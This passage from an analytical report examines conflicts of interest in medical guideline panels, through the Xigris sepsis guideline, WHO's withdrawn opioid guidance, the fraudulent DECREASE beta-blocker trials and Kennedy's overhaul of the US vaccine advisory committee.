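| Blood cultures before antibiotics | D | Strong, low certainty |

The 2004 committee explained that its grades reflected support in the literature, not a treatment's importance. But a doctor who looked only at the letters would have seen a B beside the disputed new drug and an E beside antibiotics. Lilly did not have to persuade anyone on the committee to get this result, because it had paid for a large trial with favourable results and the grading system rewarded treatments that had such trials.

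In *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures*, Eichacker and Natanson (2008) objected that the system did not account for how much experts disagreed about a treatment. They wanted committees to report doubts about the evidence and how far members agreed on each recommendation.

### What both sides accept

The critics accused Lilly of "marketing strategies masquerading as evidence-based medicine". Lilly replied that its grants were proper, that it had disclosed them and that the campaign had worked independently. It did not believe it had played any part in the guideline's content "beyond funding the initiative". The campaign said that no company employee sat on the committee or attended its meetings, and that the sponsors did not see the recommendations until a journal had accepted them. It also said that members with a potential conflict on a topic did not join the subgroup for that topic.

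| Point | The critics | Lilly and the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Lilly paid at least 90% of the cost of the first two phases | Yes | Yes, and the guideline gave the figures |
| Some committee members had ties to Lilly | Yes | Yes, and the guideline listed members' interests |
| Lilly employees wrote recommendations | Not alleged | No |
| The ethics task force and the campaign both used Belsito | Yes, as part of Lilly's plan | Yes, but Lilly called it a coincidence |
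| The campaign was part of Lilly's marketing | Yes | No |

It is hard to believe that these groups ended up with Lilly's public relations firm by coincidence. According to the 2006 article, a public relations trade association described how Belsito helped assemble the ethics task force and launch the campaign. A Lilly spokeswoman told KPBS that the company had neither recommended the firm to these groups nor directed its work for them. Belsito's role is good evidence of what Lilly hoped to gain from its grants, but it does not show that anyone told the committee what to write. Eichacker and Natanson themselves wrote that many contributors surely believed the campaign would save lives.

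There is also evidence that the committee was too lenient in assessing Xigris. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guideline, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America refused. Naomi O'Grady, who chaired the society's review panel, told KPBS that the guideline "was designed to promote a product". The panel thought the committee had rushed and had not weighed the evidence on the drug properly. *Critical Care Medicine*, which published the guideline, later removed a mention of this refusal from an editorial it had invited, according to the editorial's author.

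The campaign also left out unfavorable evidence. In October 2004, researchers presented the results of the ADDRESS trial, which found no benefit in patients at lower risk of death and confirmed the risk of bleeding. A supplement to the guideline appeared the next month without mentioning it. Printing schedules might explain that omission, but they do not explain why the campaign's manual for hospitals also left out ADDRESS, along with a failed trial in children and the safety warnings that followed both trials.

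Eichacker, one of the critics, had served on the FDA's advisory panel and voted against approving Xigris, the Sun Journal reported. Readers should know about this intellectual conflict of interest, but the funding figures and the missing trials do not depend on Eichacker's opinion of the drug.

### The revised guideline and the end of Xigris

The campaign's leaders still maintain that their safeguards kept Lilly's money away from the recommendations. But in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, Dellinger, Rhodes and colleagues (2023) write that the criticism persuaded the organisers to stop accepting industry funding. The professional societies and a charitable foundation took over the costs. The International Sepsis Forum, which takes money from industry, gave up its role in running the campaign.

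The change was less complete at first than this account suggests. No company paid for the 2008 guideline, but according to the guideline, companies, mainly Lilly, were still funding the campaign's work to get hospitals to follow its advice. The committee also discussed whether members with financial or academic interests should withdraw from decisions, but it could not agree on a threshold, so it relied on disclosure.

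The 2008 committee gave Xigris only a weak recommendation for adults and recommended strongly against it for children. This downgrade is weak evidence of what influenced the committee in 2003, although the medical blogger doctorrw (2008), in *Eli Lilly and the Surviving Sepsis Guidelines*, thought it proved the critics wrong because a committee working for Lilly would not have done it. The committee made the change without Lilly's money, with new trial results and after two years of public criticism. It had also switched to GRADE, which would probably have lowered the drug's standing anyway.

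The European regulator meanwhile asked for another trial to confirm the PROWESS result. That trial, PROWESS-SHOCK, enrolled about 1,700 patients with septic shock. Within 28 days, 26.4% of those on Xigris had died, compared with 24.2% on placebo. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial showed no sign of the benefit PROWESS had found. Lilly, which had paid for this trial too, withdrew the drug worldwide on 25 October 2011.

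The failure of Xigris does not prove that Lilly's money biased the 2004 guideline. The committee had one large positive trial, and two regulators had approved the drug, so a panel with no ties to Lilly might also have recommended it. But it might instead have waited for a second trial, as half of the FDA's advisers had wanted.

### WHO's withdrawn opioid guidance

In the Xigris case, the sponsor paid the campaign directly. In May 2019 two members of the US Congress, Katherine Clark and Hal Rogers, accused Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, of using other organisations to influence two WHO documents. The first, from 2011, advised governments on making opioids available to patients while preventing misuse. The second, from 2012, covered persisting pain in children with medical illnesses.

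WHO had not answered a letter that Clark and Rogers sent in 2017. The two worked from publicly available information, according to the Boston Globe's *Mass. lawmaker claims Purdue Pharma corrupted World Health Organization* (2019). The notes to their report, *Corrupting Influences Purdue Pharma and the WHO Report* (2019), document several links:

- A research group at the University of Wisconsin that served as a WHO collaborating centre took more than $1.6 million from Purdue between 1999 and 2010. In 2000 it had published a guideline that became the basis for WHO's 2011 document.
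- In 2007, WHO surveyed experts on which pain guidelines it should write. One of them was Kathleen Foley, an advocate of wider opioid use. Purdue had given $1.5 million to endow a professorship in Foley's name.
- Several pain societies that had taken money from opioid makers took part in the work. The report alleges that one of them, the International Association for the Study of Pain, helped to pay for both documents, according to the Washington Post's *Congressional report* (2019).

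Clark and Rogers inferred Purdue's influence from similarities between WHO's advice and the company's marketing. Their press release, *Clark, Rogers release report exposing Purdue Pharma's corrupting influence* (Office of Congresswoman Katherine Clark, 2019), says only that Purdue "appears" to have inserted its marketing strategies into WHO's work.

Some of the similarities between WHO's advice and Purdue's marketing are weak evidence of influence. WHO's older advice had three steps: ordinary painkillers, then a weak opioid such as codeine, then a strong one such as morphine. The 2012 document dropped the middle step for children, which resembles Purdue's 1996 plans to promote OxyContin as the opioid "to start with and stay with". But doctors had an independent reason to avoid codeine in children, because the rate at which the body converts it into morphine varies widely from child to child.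 Clark and Rogers also objected that WHO had set no maximum dose for children, but they cited data on overdose deaths among adults, many of them veterans with chronic pain, which is only indirect evidence about a child with cancer.

Their best example is the 2011 document's statement that fewer than 1% of patients become dependent on opioids. The congressional report links this kind of reassurance to a short letter that a medical journal published in 1980. More than 600 scholars had cited the letter inaccurately, and opioid makers had used it widely in their marketing. WHO's experts could therefore have picked up the claim from the medical literature without contact with Purdue.

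Purdue strongly denied the allegations and told the Washington Post that it had no operations outside the United States. The family that controls Purdue also owned companies that sold opioids abroad. Palliative care groups also rejected the charge, which IDPC's *Joint Position Statement on the decision by WHO to withdraw guidance documents* (2019) calls false.

WHO withdrew both documents within a month, but its explanation changed. On 14 June, WHO's *Statement on pain management guidance* (2019) cited both "perceived conflicts of interest declared by certain experts" and advice that no longer matched the evidence. Six days later, a new version gave only new scientific evidence as the reason and added that the withdrawal would "also address" any conflicts of interest. WHO's journal reprinted this second version in *Retraction of WHO guidance on opioid use* (2020). WHO did not accept in either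 version that Purdue had influenced the documents, although the headline of The Medical Republic's *WHO retracts opioid guidelines over 'influence'* suggests that it did.

WHO also did not specify which advice was out of date, so doctors could not tell what they could still safely use. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on the Revocation of WHO Guidelines on Opioid Use* (2019) complains that WHO acted without consulting the medical profession and left doctors without support in countries with no laws of their own on the subject. WHO was concerned that many patients in poorer countries could not get strong pain relief. It did not present recommendations to replace the 2011 document until May 2025, according to Medical Dialogues' *WHO unveils new guideline to improve global access to controlled medicines* (2025). ReliefWeb reported that they include a ban on misleading marketing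 of controlled medicines.

### Influence without buying a recommendation

A sponsor can gain from paying for a guideline even if the committee that writes it is completely independent. Lilly sold the only approved drug for sepsis, so almost any guideline on sepsis would have had to discuss it. Publicity about sepsis made more doctors look for the condition, and the ethics task force presented the drug's high price as a problem of rationing. The workshops then helped put the recommendation into practice.

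A company can also gain influence by funding people who already agree with it. Many pain specialists sincerely believed that doctors were leaving patients in needless pain, and Purdue's money could help them run research centres, hold conferences and advise governments. This influence is hard to prove because each expert would have given the same opinion without the money, though perhaps to a smaller audience. An AI company could likewise fund groups that already favour the safety tests on which its models do well.

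Mitchell Levy, one of the campaign's leaders, told KPBS that he saw nothing wrong with company funding as long as everybody was open about it, and that public money was too scarce to replace it. The campaign's own accounts weaken his second point. The guideline cost only about €125,000 because the experts worked for free, and the professional societies later paid for new editions. The publicity cost more than four times as much and was the part most obviously valuable to Lilly.

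### What disclosure would have revealed

The acknowledgements in the 2004 guideline gave Lilly's share of the costs to the nearest percentage point. They listed its grants as "unrestricted educational grants", which described the terms without explaining why Lilly gave the money. Readers could not learn from them that Lilly had hired Belsito to improve sales of Xigris, or that a major medical society would refuse to endorse the guideline.

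Members' personal disclosures were not always complete either. Vincent, a member of the campaign's steering committee, amended a statement of interests in an article about sepsis treatment (*Correction*, 2006). The full version lists grants or fees from 14 companies, including Lilly, and names 12 corporate sponsors of the International Sepsis Forum, which Vincent chaired.

According to WHO's first statement, its experts had declared interests too, so WHO knew about at least some of those interests when it published the guidance. But a form that asks only about an expert's own income would miss a payment to the expert's university or professional society. In June 2019 the Senate Finance Committee had to ask ten tax-exempt organisations about their financial relationships with opioid makers. WHO could have asked its partners the same question before working with them.

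Eichacker and Natanson proposed that professional societies publish online what each company contributed and what the money paid for. They also suggested a central fund, so that no single company could pay for a particular project. They doubted that disclosure would be enough and wanted to bar people with relevant ties from chairing or voting on guideline committees. The Xigris case supports their doubts, because the campaign had mostly met Levy's condition of openness in 2004 and still went on to promote the drug to hospitals as part of standard care.

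## The European guideline on beta-blockers before surgery

In 2009, the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published a guideline on protecting patients' hearts during surgery. It advised that many patients start taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, before an operation. Don Poldermans, who chaired the panel, had led several of the trials behind that advice. This gave him an intellectual conflict of interest, although no company paid for the guideline. Poldermans lost his job for scientific misconduct in 2011. The trials that had not been discredited suggested that the treatment increased deaths.

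### A small trial with a very large effect

Surgery triggers a surge of stress hormones, which make the heart beat faster and use more oxygen. Beta-blockers dampen this effect, so doctors had good reason to hope they would prevent heart attacks. Poldermans, of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, tested the idea in a series of trials called DECREASE.

*The effect of bisoprolol on perioperative mortality and myocardial infarction* (Poldermans, Boersma and colleagues, 1999) reported the first trial. The researchers screened 1,351 patients due for major blood vessel surgery and used risk factors and a heart stress test to identify those at highest risk. They then randomly assigned 59 patients to the beta-blocker bisoprolol and 53 to standard care. Within 30 days of surgery, 2 patients on bisoprolol died of heart problems and none had a non-fatal heart attack. In the standard-care group, 9 died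 of heart problems and another 9 had non-fatal heart attacks. The drug therefore appeared to prevent nine out of ten of these events.

Few treatments work that well. The team stopped the trial early because of the result. Stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect, since researchers are most likely to stop when chance has widened the gap between the groups. The comparison group received no placebo, so doctors knew which patients were on the drug.

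US organisations acted on the result anyway. *Quantity Over Quality* reports that a federal agency listed beta-blockers before surgery among the "clear opportunities for safety improvement", and that other bodies made their use a measure of hospital quality. In 2001 the agency rated the practice second among ways to prevent deaths from surgery, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*.

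### The POISE trial

The first very large test, *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008), came nine years after DECREASE. It compared metoprolol, another beta-blocker, with a placebo in 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals. Patients took the first dose two to four hours before surgery and continued for 30 days.

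| Outcome within 30 days | Metoprolol | Placebo | Difference per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome: cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 5.8% | 6.9% | 11 fewer |
| Heart attack | 4.2% | 5.7% | 15 fewer |
| Stroke | 1.0% | 0.5% | 5 more |
| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 2.3% | 8 more |

The main outcome improved even though more patients died, because it counted a mild heart attack the same as a death and left out non-fatal strokes. Fewer than half of the patients with non-fatal heart attacks had symptoms such as chest discomfort. Most patients who survived a stroke needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated.

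POISE also had fraudulent data. The organisers enrolled 9,298 patients, but routine data checks raised doubts about 752 at six hospitals in Iran and 195 linked to one research assistant in Colombia. Auditors visited the hospitals and found fraudulent activity. The committee running the trial excluded all 947 patients before it knew the results. Auditors also checked a random sample of patients' data against hospital charts at the larger hospitals and any with odd figures, and found no other major discrepancies.

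Devereaux and colleagues then pooled POISE with seven earlier trials, in an analysis that guideline writers could have read in 2009. They found no clear effect on deaths. One small trial with an extreme result, the first DECREASE trial, explained most of the disagreement between studies. When they left it out, beta-blockers increased the risk of death by 29% (95% interval 2% to 62%).

### How the 2009 panel explained POISE

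The ESC panel's 22 members included Poldermans, Jeroen Bax and Eric Boersma, who had all co-authored the 1999 trial. Bax also sat on the ESC committee that supervised and approved guidelines. In *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (Poldermans, Bax and colleagues, 2009), the panel gave its strongest rating to beta-blockers for patients with known coronary heart disease and for anyone due for high-risk surgery. It also told doctors to consider them before intermediate-risk surgery, citing DECREASE IV. The sections on stress tests and statins drew on two more of Poldermans's trials, DECREASE II and III.

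The panel reported the extra deaths in POISE but attributed them to the dose. Some patients had received 400 mg of metoprolol within 24 hours, and the trial had not increased the dose gradually. The panel recommended starting with 50 mg a day at least a week before surgery and adjusting the dose to the patient's heart rate. It advised against high doses without this adjustment.

This explanation was plausible, since dangerously low blood pressure was the complication most closely tied to the deaths in POISE. Critics later argued that the dose was not unusually high, but they considered only the first 100 mg. But the main evidence that a slow start was safer came from DECREASE. The panel was therefore relying on its chair's trials to explain away the results of POISE, which was about 75 times the size of the first DECREASE trial.

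### The misconduct inquiry in Rotterdam

Erasmus dismissed Poldermans in November 2011. Its inquiry committee had concluded that he had collected data carelessly, used patients' data without written permission, used fictitious data in one study and knowingly submitted unreliable data to conferences, according to MDedge's *Shattered trust mars Don Poldermans research*. The committee looked for the records behind five of the trials:

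- **DECREASE II:** It found only half of the patients' case forms, and the researchers had not assessed outcomes in the way their paper described.
- **DECREASE III:** It found no source documents, so it could not investigate the trial.
- **DECREASE IV:** Hospital records did not confirm many of the heart attacks in the trial's data, and the expert committee that had supposedly judged the outcomes was an invention.
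- **DECREASE V:** It found no case forms for any of the 101 patients.
- **DECREASE VI:** It found the raw data and concluded that they were fictitious.

Poldermans apologised for "administrative carelessness" and accepted responsibility for missing consent forms, but denied fraud. CardioExchange's *Erasmus Medical Center Releases Final Report on Cardiovascular Research Scandal* (2012) reports his explanation that water had damaged some of the missing files and the hospital had thrown others away. Lost files could account for the gaps in DECREASE III and V, but they do not explain why surviving hospital records contradicted the data in DECREASE IV. He and Erasmus agreed that the misconduct had not harmed the health of patients in the trials, but this did not cover patients whose doctors followed the guideline.

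The committee did not examine the first DECREASE trial because its remit covered only the previous ten years. Investigators who examined the trial later, in 2014, could not identify the patients, so they could not tell whether the published results were accurate.

### What the remaining trials showed

Bouri and colleagues, including the cardiologists Graham Cole and Darrel Francis, assessed the evidence without DECREASE in a meta-analysis published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. They found eleven randomised trials in which patients began a course of beta-blockers before non-cardiac surgery. They set aside the two from the DECREASE series and called the other nine "secure", meaning only that these trials did not belong to a discredited series. They did not check the raw data of the nine, and they excluded the first DECREASE trial because of what investigators had found in the later ones.

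| Trials | Deaths on beta-blockers | Deaths in comparison group | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine secure trials | 162 of 5,264 | 129 of 5,265 | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60) |
| Two DECREASE trials | Not pooled with the above | Not pooled with the above | 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23) |

The secure trials therefore showed a 27% increase in deaths, but the confidence interval runs from almost no increase to 60%. The result also depends mostly on one trial, POISE. Without its patients, there were 33 deaths among 1,090 people on beta-blockers and 32 among 1,088 in the comparison groups, almost the same rate. The other eight trials are too small to contradict POISE, but they do not confirm the extra deaths.

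The meta-analysis also did not settle whether a gradual start is safer. *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), a later review, concluded that starting a beta-blocker within a day of surgery prevents heart attacks but increases deaths and strokes. Without the DECREASE trials, there was too little evidence about starting two or more days before surgery, and very little support for the panel's theory about the dose, though that theory may still be right.

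### The slow revision

When Erasmus dismissed Poldermans, the ESC kept its guideline in place and defended it as the work of many experts who had drawn on studies from several countries. In 2013 the ESC and two US heart associations advised doctors, in a joint notice now attached to the guideline, not to start beta-blockers routinely before surgery and to decide case by case. In the summer of 2014, almost three years after the dismissal, the ESC downgraded the recommendation and excluded the discredited papers.

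*Perioperative β blockade* (Cole and Francis, 2014) criticised the delay. According to The BMJ, Cole and Francis also thought the revision did not go far enough, because supporters of the treatment still relied on a study by the same team. They suspected that this study might be fraudulent too, but nobody has established that it was.

### Disputed estimates of the number of deaths

Bouri and colleagues calculated how many deaths the United Kingdom might avoid by abandoning the advice. About 47,286 people a year died there within 30 days of high- or intermediate-risk surgery. If starting a beta-blocker multiplies the risk of death by 1.27, not starting one divides it by the same number:

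47,286 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.27) ≈ 10,000 deaths a year

The team presented this as an upper limit. The calculation assumes that everyone who died had newly started a beta-blocker, although some doctors ignored the guideline and some patients were already taking the drug. It also applies the results of POISE to a guideline that advised against the POISE regimen. If the true relative risk is 1.01, the bottom of the interval, the figure falls below 500. Francis told a blog run by the *New England Journal of Medicine* that nobody could reliably assess the true number.

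In January 2014, Cole and Francis published a far larger estimate in the *European Heart Journal*, the ESC's own journal: about 800,000 deaths in Europe over five years. Other reasonable inputs give a much lower total. The 2009 panel had estimated that surgeons in Europe carried out 7 million major operations a year on patients with cardiac risk. If every one of those patients had started the drug, eight extra deaths per 1,000, as in POISE, would make 56,000 a year, or 280,000 over five years. These figures show that the possible harm was large, but they are all estimates, not counts of actual deaths.

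The journal took the article down within 48 hours and at first gave no explanation on its website, according to Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014). The editor said the article had not gone through proper peer review. In February the journal published an editorial responding to the controversy, according to Medical Xpress' *Beta blockers and perioperative care* (2014). BioSpace's *A “Disappeared” Article, Finally Published, Raises More Disturbing Questions Of Scientific Misconduct* objects that readers could not see the article the editorial was answering. A revised version appeared eight months after the original. An estimate this uncertain needed careful review, but the journal was owned by the society under criticism, so it had particular reason to explain its decision openly.

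### A chair who judged his own trials

The usual rules on financial conflicts would not have caught this problem. The ESC paid for the guideline, kept industry out and collected disclosure forms from every member. Anyone who read the reference list could see that Poldermans had led the DECREASE trials. According to MDedge's *β-Blocker Plus Statin Cut Perioperative Events*, he had also told a congress in Barcelona that beta-blockers worked well enough to make stress tests unnecessary for patients at intermediate risk.

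The conflict mattered most when the panel had to interpret POISE. If the dose explained the deaths, Poldermans's work remained the best guide to treatment, but otherwise much of it had pointed doctors in the wrong direction. A chair can influence such a decision without dishonesty, by choosing what the panel discusses and which explanations it takes seriously.

A different chair might not have changed the advice. The 19 other members who had not worked on the 1999 trial also signed the guideline, and US heart associations, whose own panel had read the same published papers, endorsed beta-blockers for similar patients.

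### What GRADE could have caught

The ESC panel used its own rating scale. GRADE would have given it several reasons to doubt the first DECREASE trial:

| Domain | What reviewers could have noticed |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Doctors knew who was on the drug, and the team stopped the trial early |
| Imprecision | Only 20 patients died or had a heart attack, and a trial designed to detect a 25% reduction would have needed about 450 patients per group |
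| Inconsistency | Larger, placebo-controlled trials did not find the same benefit |
| Indirectness | All the patients had abnormal stress tests, but the panel's advice covered anyone having high-risk surgery |
| Publication bias | The early trials with favourable results were all small |

Reviewers could have rated the trial as low or very low certainty on these grounds without suspecting anyone of misconduct. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's leading developers, helped to run POISE, so he also had an intellectual stake in the question. But the weaknesses in the table are plain from the published reports.

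None of the five domains tests whether the data are real. An invented trial can report perfect randomisation, no missing patients and any number of participants. DECREASE IV reported 533 patients on bisoprolol and a fall in cardiac events from 6.0% to 2.1%. Its agreement with the first trial would have looked like consistency, although both came from the same team. In *Perioperative β blockade*, a letter to the *BMJ*, Bolsin, Colson and Marsiglio (2013) point out that evidence-based medicine implicitly requires evidence that is not fraudulent.

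### Checking the raw data

Detecting fabrication requires comparing a study's data with records the researchers did not create. The POISE organisers did this with hospital charts, as did the Rotterdam committee when it looked for the heart attacks reported in DECREASE IV. The ESC panel had no procedure for it. Guideline panels usually work from published articles and rarely have the staff or legal right to open patients' files. METR was in a similar position with Anthropic's staff survey, because it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

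A panel that cites hundreds of studies cannot audit them all, but it could concentrate on the few that support its strongest recommendations. It could ask who had monitored each trial, whether the case forms still existed and whether an outsider could check a random sample. Just asking whether the forms still existed would have exposed the state of the DECREASE archive. In 2009, however, the chair was best placed to order such a check, and it would have been an audit of his own trials.

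### Whether trial authors belong on panels

There is a good case for keeping researchers like Poldermans involved, because people who have run trials of a treatment often know the most about it, including practical details that never appear in the published paper. To make its point about the POISE dose, the panel needed someone who understood how doctors adjust beta-blockers.

The usual compromise lets trial authors give evidence but not chair the panel or vote. Under that rule, Poldermans could have argued that the dose explained the deaths in POISE, the POISE investigators could have replied, and members who had worked on neither trial would have decided. Those members might still have deferred to Poldermans as the more famous expert, especially if he stayed in the room while they deliberated. If they had believed him, they would have been relying on the same unchecked data.

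## The US vaccine advisory committee and the choice of panel members

Barring trial authors from voting would have reduced Don Poldermans's influence over the European Society of Cardiology's guideline, but somebody would still have had to choose the voters. In the United States, the health secretary chooses the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members, citing conflicts of interest, and appointed replacements. A federal judge blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees in March 2026, and the committee had not met again by early October.

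### Rules on who may sit on a panel

The main American rules on panel membership come from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), written by an expert committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises policymakers and the public on health. In 2015 the Guidelines International Network, then an association of 100 organisations, issued nine principles on conflicts of interest. The American College of Physicians' *Guidelines International Network issues principles for managing conflicts of interest* (2015) lists the most important ones.

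| Point | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | Guidelines International Network, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Has no conflicts | Has no direct financial or relevant indirect conflicts; if that is impossible, an unconflicted co-chair leads the panel |
| Other members | Have no conflicts where possible; those with conflicts are a minority at most | Developers make every possible effort to avoid conflicted members |
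| Voting | No separate rule | Nobody with a direct financial conflict helps decide the direction or strength of a recommendation |
| Funding | Funders play no part in developing the guideline | No requirement for sponsors to disclose their own interests |
| Oversight | Members declare their interests to whoever convenes the panel | A separate committee writes and applies the rules |

On a panel of 17, the Institute of Medicine's limit would allow eight conflicted members, and all eight could vote. Under the network's principles, members with a direct financial conflict could discuss particular topics but would have to leave the room while the others decided on the recommendation. The Institute also suggests that experts who have conflicts but rare knowledge should advise the panel as consultants instead of joining it.

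By 2011, some organisations had reached compromises. Two American heart associations let up to half of a panel's members have industry ties but barred those members from voting on recommendations related to their ties. The American College of Chest Physicians put research methods specialists without conflicts of interest in charge of rating the evidence, alongside clinical experts who might have conflicts.

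Neither set of rules stops a company from paying for a guideline. The Institute of Medicine only bars funders from helping to develop it, and Eli Lilly maintained that it met that condition in the Surviving Sepsis Campaign.

Keeping out people with conflicts of interest does not ensure that the remaining members know enough, so the Institute of Medicine (2011) has a separate standard on expertise. It calls for a mix of clinicians, methods specialists and people the guideline will affect. The panel should include a current or former patient and a representative of a patient or consumer group, at least when it sets its questions and reviews the draft. Panels should also train these members to assess evidence, because otherwise they may have little influence.

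Some research supports the call for mixed panels. The Institute cites a review in which doctors who performed a procedure were more likely than others to judge it appropriate. Five studies compared panels drawn from several disciplines with panels from one, and the mixed panels generally made more cautious recommendations. A surgeon may sincerely believe in an operation and also earn a living from it, so a panel of surgeons can lean towards surgery even if no company has paid any of them.

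Organisations often break their own rules on conflicts of interest. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that required most panel members to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had produced a guideline in which most panel members disclosed financial ties to companies. The guidelines themselves contained the disclosures, so the organisations could have found these breaches before publication.

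### The evidence that conflicts affect recommendations

These rules are based on the assumption that members with conflicts of interest make different recommendations from members without them. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined the studies that had tested this for drugs and medical devices. A relative risk above 1 means that authors or committees with financial conflicts more often favoured the drug or device.

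| What the studies compared | Amount of evidence | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Advisory committees' overall decisions | 629 reports | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews, which have no systematic search | 457 reviews | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| All four kinds of document together | 13 studies | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |
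| Individual committee members' votes | 17,816 votes | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.21) |

The estimate for guidelines matches the combined one but is much less certain. Its interval puts conflicted guidelines anywhere from 7% less likely to 69% more likely to favour a product. The combined interval excludes zero effect, but the researchers decided on that analysis only after seeing the data, and it mixes guidelines with editorials, whose writers have far more freedom to express opinions.

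Confounding is a bigger problem than chance. In 15 of the 21 studies in the review, the documents being compared could differ in other ways, such as which drug they discussed or which patients they covered. Companies may also prefer to hire experts who already like their products, in which case the favorable opinion would come before the payment. Other flaws could hide a real effect. In 11 of the studies, researchers counted only conflicts disclosed in the documents, so some authors counted as independent may have had undisclosed ties. Nejstgaard and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low, depending on the type of document and on how they applied GRADE.

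There is even less evidence on other kinds of conflict. One study of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening found that panels with a radiologist were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, which includes no difference. The result also does not isolate the effect of intellectual interests, because radiologists earn money from screening.

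Readers have drawn different advice from these figures. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* suggests relying mainly on documents by authors without financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* stresses that the influence of conflicts "remains uncertain". The two positions are compatible, because a doctor with two equally thorough guidelines loses nothing by choosing the independent one, even if the conflicts in the other did not affect its recommendations.

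### Setting a limit on conflicted members

An organisation that caps the number of conflicted members may lose expertise, and the review offers little guidance on where to set the cap. Nejstgaard and colleagues found no difference between groups in which most members had conflicts and groups in which fewer than half did, but they had too little data to rule one out. None of the studies reported whether a conflicted chair has more influence than an ordinary member.

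A simple calculation shows why half is not a natural threshold. Suppose a panel of 17 decides by majority, and members without conflicts vote for a drug 50% of the time. If the ratio of 1.14 for individual votes reflects a real effect of conflicts, conflicted members would vote for it 57% of the time. Assuming that everyone votes independently, the drug's chance of winning would be:

- 50% with no conflicted members
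- about 55% with four
- about 61% with eight

Each conflicted member adds a little over one percentage point, with no jump when they become a majority. The true effect could be larger if they persuade colleagues during discussion, or zero if something else explains the difference in votes. Limiting them to a minority mainly ensures that they cannot win a vote on their own.

The sensible limit on conflicted members therefore depends on how much expertise it would exclude. For a common condition with thousands of specialists, an organisation can probably fill a whole panel with unconflicted people, so even weak evidence of bias justifies a strict cap. For a rare disease, the same cap might exclude everyone who has treated it. The panel could then hear from the conflicted experts but let only unconflicted members vote. A rule that the chair must have no conflicts is easier to justify, both because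 it affects only one seat and because the chair decides what the panel discusses.

### Kennedy's argument for removing the committee

ACIP has more power than most guideline panels. Its recommendations help determine which vaccines needy children receive free and which ones private insurers must cover at no charge to the patient, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, a report from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota. A vaccine maker therefore has much to gain from a favourable vote. Kennedy, a long-time critic of vaccines, had promised senators before taking office that he would not alter the committee.

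The secretary argued that conflicts of interest had compromised ACIP, the vaccine advisory committee. The general concern is reasonable. The Institute of Medicine cites a study of Food and Drug Administration advisory committees in which members regularly disclosed valuable financial interests but rarely withdrew from decisions. If the same happened at ACIP, disclosure would not have protected the public, and a secretary would have had good reason to intervene.

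The argument for removing all 17 members depends on facts about each of them. A member who owns shares in a vaccine maker has a different interest from one whose university once received a grant to run a trial. It also matters whether the tie was current, whether it concerned the vaccine under discussion and whether the member had voted on that vaccine. These details could justify removing some members or requiring them to recuse themselves from particular votes, but they would justify removing all 17 only if every member had a serious conflict that recusal could not manage.

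A secretary who dismisses a panel over conflicts of interest should apply the same test to the replacements and to whoever picks them. CIDRAP reports that Kennedy has made millions of dollars working with lawyers suing a vaccine manufacturer. The Institute of Medicine counts expert witness fees as a financial conflict for panel members, so its definition extends beyond people who profit from a product's success. Its rules cover panel members and funders but set no conditions for the official who appoints the panel.

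### The new members and the hepatitis B vote

Critics of the new committee complained mainly that its members lacked expertise. CIDRAP describes the replacements as people who had cast doubt on the safety of vaccines. Peter Hotez, who helps run a vaccine research centre in Texas, said Kennedy had filled the committee with unqualified people.

People who have publicly opposed vaccines have an intellectual conflict when they vote on vaccines, and so do people who have spent their careers promoting them. Nejstgaard and colleagues warn against treating every belief as a conflict, since no researcher is free of preconceptions. A panel can reasonably include a few sceptics, who may notice weaknesses that others have missed. The problem is greater when one official chooses all the members because they share a view, whether for or against vaccines, since nobody is left to challenge it.

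In September 2025 the new committee recommended that children under four no longer receive the combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and it postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). It later voted to end the recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B shot, and to let parents and doctors decide together for babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus.

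ACIP's usual procedure, which is based on GRADE, would have required a systematic review comparing a dose at birth with a later dose in babies of mothers who tested negative. According to Kevin Ault, a former committee member, the committee instead focused on one study suggesting that the shot was unsafe and did not consider dozens of others. He told CIDRAP that the new committee did not seem able to assess evidence "in any type of organized fashion".

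Ault belonged to the old system and may have been inclined to judge its successor harshly. The form of the new recommendation is also defensible, because leaving the decision to parents and doctors resembles a conditional recommendation, which a GRADE panel might choose if babies at low risk gained little from an early dose. But a panel cannot know how much they gain if it looks at only one study. If Ault's account is right, the committee skipped the systematic search, and rating or discussing the evidence afterward could not make up for that.

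An evidence-to-decision form could have shown whether the members disagreed with their predecessors about the safety data or about how to weigh a small benefit against parents' preferences. A new panel may legitimately bring different values to the same evidence, but it still needs to consider all of it.

### The court order

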